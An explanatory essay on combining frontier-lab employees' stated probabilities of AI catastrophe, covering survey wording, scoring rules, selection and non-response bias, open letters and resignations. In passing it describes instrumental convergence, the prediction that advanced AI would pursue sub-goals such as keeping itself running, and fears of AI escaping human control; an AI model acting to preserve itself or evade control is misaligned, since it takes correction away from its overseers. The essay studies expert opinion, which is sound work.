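# How to aggregate AI lab employees' beliefs about catastrophic risk

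## What are insider risk beliefs, and why are they hard to average?

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some of their employees think the technology could lead to human extinction or something about as bad, and some give a probability. Insider risk beliefs are the probabilities that current or recent employees of these companies (insiders) give to such a catastrophe. Outsiders have reason to want these probabilities because insiders see models and incidents that nobody else sees. But a simple average isn't enough to combine them into one figure (aggregation, or pooling), partly because the insiders who give them are an unusual group under unusual pressures, and partly because they have often answered different questions.

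### Who the insiders are and what they know

Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Some lab employees train the models. Others do alignment research, which studies whether a model does what its developers intend and how to make it do so. Many more work in security, product engineering, policy, law or sales. There is no reason to expect a contracts lawyer to know what someone running safety tests knows.

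The best-placed staff can know important things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Staff saw them during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the company paused access to the model. Until OpenAI published that account, only insiders could factor those failures into their risk estimates. Insiders can also know about safety plans before the public does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

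Thirteen current and former lab employees wrote in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They added that broad confidentiality agreements keep staff from talking about it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, counts internal discussions as confidential in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, along with details of safety systems that would give a competitor no advantage.

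Some outsiders also have inside information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also shared the models' raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. A few outsiders have therefore seen inside four companies, while most insiders know only their own, and perhaps only part of it.

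### One name, several questions

P(doom) is the usual name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Published values cover nearly the whole scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from the question itself.

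Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed three estimates together when warnings by Anthropic staff drew wide attention in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has given 10% to 20% for extinction, with no date attached. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The average is about 17%, but it has no clear meaning because the estimates cover different outcomes and time frames.

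A forecast's time horizon is easily lost when the forecast is restated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", then a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the risk were spread evenly across those ten years, a 10% chance over the decade would mean only about 4% over the four years to 2030.

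*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey in this area, deliberately varied the wording of its risk questions. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in the autumn of 2023. They were AI researchers in general, not lab insiders, but no comparable set of wordings exists for insiders. Each person answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a broader question that assumed the eventual existence of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

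| Outcome | Cause or condition | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | None given | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | None given | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | High-level machine intelligence exists | The long run | 5% | 9% |

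In the second row, the median and mean probabilities of extinction from losing control of AI are higher than those of extinction from AI advances of any kind. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question, and the jump in the median may be little more than people choosing between two round numbers. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into a difference between 5% and 10%.

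The word "disempowerment" also causes difficulty, because it covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, concedes in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. In an informal online poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The survey discussed in *Is one question combining the risk of "too much" AI use* defined catastrophe more broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, that includes a plague that better AI would have stopped.

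Risk estimates are hard to compare unless their conditions are specified as clearly as their outcomes. Suppose two employees both think that superhuman AI, once built, has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe soon afterwards. One gives a 90% chance that somebody builds it within ten years, and the other gives 30%. Asked for p(doom) within the decade, they will say about 18% and 6%. They will seem to disagree about how safe superhuman AI is, although they disagree only about how soon it will be built.

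### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Researchers can survey insiders to learn what they believe or to estimate how large the risk is, but succeeding at one doesn't ensure success at the other. A perfect survey of English physicians in 1850 would have found that most of them blamed cholera on bad air, when it spreads mainly through contaminated water.

Researchers who run such surveys tend to be more careful than the people who quote them about treating the answers as forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes those answers as valuable for what they reveal about perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. Grace and colleagues also warn against treating their respondents'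 predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, but want them to count as one piece of evidence among several.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. One is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can show that to be false. This requires only the first aim, learning what people believe. The other is that government decisions always rely on some view of the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-makers' unstated ones. This reason is about accuracy, so it requires some evidence that the people surveyed guess well.

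### Scoring a probability

Elicitation is a procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Small changes in the procedure can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing, and the other half for the chance that it would exist by a given year. Respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away under one format and 34 years away under the other. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

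AI Impacts doubts that this effect carries over to AI researchers. It knows of only one such result, and respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, not tiny ones. That reply seems fair, but it supports the view that researchers mean it when they say 5%, without showing whether 5% is right.

Forecasters normally settle that by scoring forecasts against what happened. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. For single forecasts, the common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

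| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 40% | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an employee believes the risk is 10%. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she reports 40% to sound the alarm, it doubles to 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18. Someone who believes q and reports p adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, which is zero only when p equals q. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, the same employee would expect 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting zero, so the rule would reward her for denying a risk she believes in.

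None of this works for extinction, because nobody would be left to compute the score or care about it. Only the right-hand column of the table can apply, and there the penalty for a forecast of p is p². Forecasters therefore do best by reporting zero whatever they believe, so the rule is no longer proper. A forecast with no end date has the further problem that "it did not happen" is never final.

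Observers would learn little from survival to a fixed date in any case. If humanity is still here in 2036, the forecaster who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and the one who said 40% will have given it 60%, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.5. Nobody can check calibration on an event that happens at most once. Forecasters can build up a record on nearer events, such as the AI milestones that Grace and colleagues also asked about, but it would take a further argument to show that skill at dating milestones carries over to judging extinction. Some methods score answers without waiting for an outcome, but they reward honesty rather than accuracy about the event.

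### From a belief to a published number

There is no outcome to check the figure against, so we can only examine how it was produced. Five things shape the number that appears in a newspaper: who works at the lab, who answers, what they have come to believe, what they are willing to say, and how somebody combines the answers.

Surveying more people reduces the sampling noise in an average but not its bias. The average's expected squared error is bias² + σ²/n, where σ is the spread of individual answers and n is the number of respondents, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts raised the number of answers to its main extinction question from 149 to 1,321. The standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, fell from about 1.8 percentage points to about 0.6, while the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Grace and colleagues similarly attribute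 the narrower band around their 2023 forecasts of machine intelligence to the larger sample, not to any convergence of opinion.

Averages of lab employees' beliefs are subject to self-selection, because people join or leave a lab partly because of the beliefs being surveyed. Someone who thinks the work will probably kill everyone may refuse the job, and so may someone who thinks AI is hype. Others join because they are worried. It isn't obvious which way this biases the average, but surveying every employee would not remove the bias. The average also depends on the mix of jobs. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, safety researchers scored 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while industry staff scored 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the exact gap is unreliable, but hiring a hundred more safety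 researchers would very likely raise a lab's average p(doom) without anybody changing their mind.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different beliefs from those who don't. In a hypothetical lab of 5,300 people, 1,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 4,300 put it at 5%, so the true average is 9.7%. If 40% of the worried group and 10% of the rest reply, the survey average is 17%. If reminders double both response rates, the sample grows from 830 to 1,660 but the average stays at 17%.

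Response rates in actual surveys are low enough to allow this: 15% for Grace and colleagues, 10% for Field and, by AI Impacts' account, 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said they suspected an alarmist slant in the AI Impacts results. AI Impacts has a decent answer for its own headline figure, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%. A lab survey could hardly repeat that check, since few people at a lab can have avoided thinking about the subject.

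Petitions are worse than surveys in this respect because they have no sampling frame, the list of people from whom a survey's respondents are drawn. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The roughly 1,200 signatures don't show why everyone else did not sign.

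Colleagues read the same internal documents and eat lunch together, and they may drift towards one another's views (conformity) or towards the conclusion they would like to be true (motivated reasoning). Their errors then become correlated. If the correlation between any two colleagues' errors is 0.2, the average of any number of their estimates is no more precise than the average from five people with independent errors. This doesn't matter if the survey aims only to record what staff believe, but it makes the average a less reliable estimate of the risk itself.

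Employees may state a different number from the one they believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that senior people soften their phrasing in the press and express fear in private. That is one departing employee's account, but there is a small piece of harder evidence in *A Right to Warn*, where all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Pressure can also come from peers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in a similar survey, which the commenter believed was anonymous, when respected peers would probably say 10%. The commenter entered the true figure anyway. If others in the same position understate theirs, surveying a thousand more of them won't remove the bias.

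Even if everyone answers honestly, the result depends on the formula used to combine their answers. The 1,321 people who answered the main extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates, which raise the mean but not the median. Both figures correctly summarize the data, and surveying more people would make each more precise without narrowing the gap between them.

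## What do lab employees say about the risk so far?

No published survey appears to have drawn a random sample of a lab's whole staff. Outsiders have to piece together what employees of Anthropic or OpenAI think about catastrophic risk from broader surveys that included some of them, interviews, and statements by employees who chose to speak publicly. Labs have polled their own staff about how capable a new model is, but those polls don't measure beliefs about catastrophic risk.

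### Surveys that reached some insiders

Five surveys come closest to showing what lab employees think about the risk. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a very gloomy view of AI, sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk. AI Impacts, Severin Field and a team at University College London (UCL) each surveyed AI researchers more broadly. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, polled the people due to attend.

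| Survey | People asked | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 44 (38%) | Chance that the future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Median 30%, mean 40% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%), of whom 1,321 saw this question | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
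| Field, 2025 | AI experts | 111 (10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | AI researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 (4%) | "What worries you most about AI?" | Few mentioned extinction |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | People attending the summit | 59 who agreed to publication | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

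The medians range from 5% to 30%, probably mostly because the surveys asked different groups of people. The fairest comparison is between the summit poll and the version of the AI Impacts question that had a 100-year limit. Both asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment over roughly the next century, but the summit median was 25% and the published researchers' median was 5%. The more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys may explain part of the gap. But even the lowest answer in the summit results was 5%, the same as the published researchers' median.

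Some of a lab's employees would fit into one group or the other, but many belong to neither, so neither group's median can be used as the lab's.

Bensinger's survey comes closest to giving a figure for a single lab. On the question in the table, respondents who marked OpenAI as their affiliation gave a median of 26% and a mean of about 21%, while those who marked MIRI gave a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. Leaving out the five MIRI respondents would lower the overall mean from about 40% to about 35%.

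The OpenAI figure doesn't cover the whole lab, though. Most staff would never have received the survey, because Bensinger asked a contact there to forward it only to those who worked on long-term AI topics. He also wrote directly to some people who had recently left. Only 27 of the 44 respondents gave an affiliation, and they were spread over five organisations, so the OpenAI group was small. DeepMind's researchers were invited in the same way, but no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Either none of them replied or some did and didn't give an affiliation.

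His wording was also broad enough to cover a future that is drastically worse than it might have been but in which nobody dies. One respondent couldn't tell whether it meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been even better, and gave a number between their estimates for the two.

A second survey of the same field, at about the same time, produced much lower estimates. Its organisers wrote to four of Bensinger's groups, eight others and some independent researchers, but not to OpenAI or DeepMind. Their 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The question covered misuse of AI as well as accidents, so if anything the answers should have been higher than Bensinger's. Part of the explanation is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The answer menu may also have lowered the estimates, because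 it had fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, and respondents could easily have inferred that low answers were normal.

The summit's organisers acknowledge that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, recommended memos that argued for those ideas, and then polled them. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Even if both are right, the poll is a poor guide to what a lab's employees believe. Its wording is also a problem. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the respondent thought might not even be bad.

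### Surveys of the wider research field

AI Impacts has by far the best-documented survey, but it sampled only people who publish research. This includes some lab scientists but leaves out security engineers, product staff, lawyers and researchers whose employers keep their work private. In 2023, AI Impacts compared industry with academia, and the median risk estimate was at least 5% in both groups. It made the comparison to check whether people who recognised the survey's organisers were driving up the result, and "industry" included any company whose staff publish research, not just AI labs.

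These researchers' answers can be quoted to support either alarm or reassurance. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These answers don't contradict each other, because people can think AI will probably go well without being sure. Nearly half of the optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

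These answers are also getting old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as coming soon. The 2023 wave came before any of the incidents that alarmed lab staff in 2026, but it isn't safe to assume that researchers have become more worried since. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was only 2%.

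In Field's survey, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as the table shows, but the industry staff among them leaned towards the view that people overstate those risks. Someone can hold both opinions, and "industry" again means more than the frontier labs. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who already worry go and read the arguments, in which case teaching them to everyone else would change few minds. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for labs, where many employees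 must have met the arguments at work.

The UCL survey asked AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, which measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks that a flood of fake news is already happening may well write about fake news. The survey therefore can't support the headline in which the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not", an answer that seems to directly challenge AI Impacts.

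The AI Impacts data show the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not among the top five concerns. So researchers can rank extinction well down their list of worries and still give it a probability far higher than people would accept for a fatal plane crash.

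AI Impacts objects that the UCL team didn't make clear how it chose whom to ask, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, and doesn't seem to have reported any effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending its own rival survey, but these complaints are reasonable. Its survey has critics too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer".

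Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer poll that drew attention in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have moved a long way in three years, though the two polls asked different questions. We also can't infer how likely researchers think a catastrophe is from their support for a slowdown. A researcher might want to slow down because of job losses, and another might put the risk at 20% and want to press on for fear of what a rival would build. The poll also covers AI researchers in general, so it has the same limits as the others as evidence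 about lab employees.

### Interviews

Interviewers can reach lab staff whom a survey of authors would miss, and can ask them to explain their answers. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more powerful version of itself, which then designs the next. Field reports that researchers at the top AI companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. Gladstone AI, an American firm, also interviewed lab staff for its 2024 report to the US State Department.

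Interviews of this kind are good for finding out why somebody is worried. In Field's case, the answer is specific enough that a later survey could ask employees when they expect AI to take over most AI research, and how likely a catastrophe would be after that. But the interviewer picks the participants, and people who agree to talk for an hour about runaway AI are likely to have views on it, so you can't tell from 25 people chosen this way whether a worry is common in a company of thousands.

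### The July 2026 letter

The largest public expression of concern by lab employees is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal to the US government for the means to slow AI development. Its signers see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. An early version listed 1,171 signers, and by September there were more than 1,300. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and people outside the largest labs, such as John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines.

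The letter doesn't include a probability of catastrophe, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that they want the option to pause but don't want a pause. Somebody who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could want that option as a modest precaution, while somebody who puts it at 50% could want it desperately.

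The 76 personal comments on the site vary accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Will Yager of Anthropic compares AI to splitting the atom, with immense potential for both good and harm, and thinks the world should take its time. Schulman signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

The letter can't show a consensus, because we know how many employees signed it but not how many saw it and could have signed. Even which companies to count is debatable, because some signers give their employer as Google and others as Google DeepMind, and the two have very different headcounts. The letter therefore doesn't support what Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan, which was that it showed "strong consensus".

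Even if we knew the headcount, we couldn't tell from the number of signatures how many employees are worried. Suppose the companies concerned have 20,000 eligible employees between them, and that only worried people sign. The letter would get 1,300 signatures if 10% of employees were worried and 65% of those signed, or if 65% were worried and 10% of those signed. Collecting signatures for another month wouldn't tell us which was true.

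The letter gives a minimum number of worried employees. More than a thousand people who work on frontier AI, including some who run the research, signed a public statement about losing control of it. This shows that such worries exist inside the labs, but little more. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, about three quarters of the company's employees would not have signed.

### Resignations and posts

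Employees who speak for themselves sometimes give a number, which makes their statements easier to compare with surveys but also easier to read too much into. The most widely read case began with Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views by Axios' count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". His impression deserves some weight because few people can compare the two companies from experience, but it is one person's view and probably formed mostly from the teams he worked with.

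Two Anthropic employees who had not resigned then backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, gave his figure of more than 10% in his reply and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" could mean his team, the company's leaders or most of its staff. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

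Both of these figures are lower limits. Someone who says "more than 10%" might believe 11% or 60%, so averaging the two statements would give only a lower limit on the pair's average, not an estimate of what either person believes. Axios adds that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, some of these 10% answers are closer to "I can't rule it out" than to a considered forecast, and interviewers would need to ask a follow-up question to tell which.

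Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that the typical respondent gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But the survey question, unlike Hubinger's, had no end date and also covered disempowerment, so a respondent could consistently answer 10% to it and 1% to Hubinger's.

Like the letter, posts have no known denominator, so outsiders can't tell how many employees with each view kept quiet. Selection is probably stronger for posts than for the letter. An employee who puts the risk at one in a thousand has little reason to announce it during a public panic, while one who puts it at 30% has a reason to speak but several reasons not to. Axios reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and colleagues who were thinking of posting their own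 number will have noticed that reaction.

The other Anthropic employee to respond was Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team and was writing in a personal capacity. He made a claim that a survey could test: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, a simple average over all employees would understate the concern of those who know most, since senior staff are more likely to know about unreleased models and incidents at first hand. But senior staff could be more concerned for other reasons. For instance, the company's earliest recruits may have joined because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely their respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, but they surveyed published researchers in general, so Marks could still be right about labs.

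He has daily contact with the people he describes, unlike most outsiders, but he could still misjudge what they think. Bensinger knew the AI safety community well, and in 2017, after talking it over with a researcher he trusted, he predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put more than a 10% chance on a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems. When he asked in 2021, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave a chance that high. That is 58%, more than 20 percentage points below his forecast. Nineteen answers are too few to prove him wrong, and he thought opinion in the field had probably shifted in the meantime.

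## How does it distort the average that people choose to join, leave and answer?

Marks and Bensinger were both guessing at what their colleagues believe. A survey would be better than a guess, but it would count only the people who joined the lab, stayed and replied. Each of those choices can depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, and each can raise or lower the average.

### How the average moves when nobody changes their mind

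Suppose 10,000 researchers are qualified to work at a lab. Half of them put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 20%. The lab hires 500 of the calmer researchers but only 200 of the worried ones, because many worried people refuse to apply. Half of the worried staff then resign. When the lab is surveyed, 60% of the remaining worried staff answer, compared with 20% of the calmer staff.

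| Stage | People who say 2% | People who say 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualified researchers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 11% |
| Hired by the lab | 500 | 200 | 7.1% |
| Still at the lab | 500 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Answered the survey | 100 | 60 | 8.75% |

The survey's average of 8.75% is closer to the profession's 11% than the true staff average of 5.0% is, but only because two errors partly cancel. Worried people are scarce at the lab, which lowers the average, and the ones who remain are unusually keen to answer, which raises it. If the survey team followed up until everybody replied, the average would fall to 5.0%, which would measure staff beliefs more accurately but would be a worse estimate of what qualified researchers believe.

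The three effects multiply if you count in odds. Worried and calm researchers start out in equal numbers, so the odds are 1. Worried researchers are 0.4 times as likely as calm ones to join the lab, 0.5 times as likely to stay and 3 times as likely to answer. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6, the ratio of 60 to 100 in the last row. A survey shows only this final ratio. At another lab, worried researchers might be 1.2 times as likely to join, equally likely to stay and half as likely to answer. The ratio would again be 0.6 and the survey average 8.75%, but the true staff average would be 11.8%.

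### Who joins

The example assumes that worried people stay away. If they had joined to help, and the lab had hired 500 worried researchers and 200 calm ones, its staff average would have started at 14.9% instead of 7.1%. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, as Nolan notes, so it probably attracts more worried applicants than a company that sells itself on its products. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a Harvard talk, similarly mentions that for AI researchers in general, understanding the technical problems could raise their estimates, while the beliefs that led them into the career could lower them.

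Nobody seems to have compared the risk estimates of people who accepted lab jobs with those of people who turned them down. Most of the evidence on joining is instead about when people expect human-level AI to arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, especially the part aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. "Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, so an optimist in this sense can still have a very high p(doom).

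The data fit that argument. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* grouped public predictions made since 2000 by who made them. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 in 13 predictions from AGI researchers, 2051 in 16 from other AI researchers and 2101 in 6 from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These samples are so small that the exact gaps mean little.

An earlier analysis of the same collection, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI*, seemed to show the opposite. It reported that, among 95 predictions, those by experts were indistinguishable from those by non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", not whether an expert had made it, so people such as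 the inventor Ray Kurzweil were counted in both groups. Armstrong then redid the analysis by group and found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 13% of outsiders' predictions, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

People inside the field do expect AI sooner, but that doesn't prove they are biased, since a belief that leads people to join a field can still turn out to be right. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* points out that they might be close enough to the work to see what is coming, in which case outsiders should listen to them more. The AI Impacts surveys give this some support, because the wider field's forecasts moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, towards the AGI researchers' dates.

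AI Impacts also argues that most of any such gap should be error in the smaller group's average. In the example, hiring 700 people moves the lab's average from 11% to 7.1%, but it moves the average of the 9,300 researchers left outside only to 11.3%. The pressures on p(doom) run in different directions, so the gap can't serve as a ceiling on the bias, as it could if they all ran in one direction. A lab could repel worried people but teach its staff alarming things, and end up with the same average as the outside world.

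Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford gave an average 24% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of those conferences, on AGI's impacts and risks, and hosted the other, so the result may reflect who came to Oxford more than who builds AGI. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the people who choose to work on AGI are the ones who think it safe.

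### Who leaves

The clearest public record of departures is from OpenAI's safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo thought the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

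Losing 14 of 30 people is close to the one half in the example. But the count comes from a man who had left four months earlier, and it matters only when compared with departures among OpenAI's other researchers. CNN (2026) notes that senior people often move around in a young industry. If nearly half of the other researchers had also left in those months, the mix of opinion would hardly have changed. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to make this comparison.

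In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", and the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Coxon followed in September. People leave for different reasons, so a resignation doesn't necessarily remove someone with a high p(doom) from a lab. Sharma didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of his employer that is compatible with almost any p(doom). Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that is safe and beneficial, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), though departing founders may say such things out of politeness.

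Some employees leave because they are fired. OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). CNN describes a report that the company also fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. Her case is a safety dispute and belongs in any count of safety departures, but it is not evidence of what she thought about extinction.

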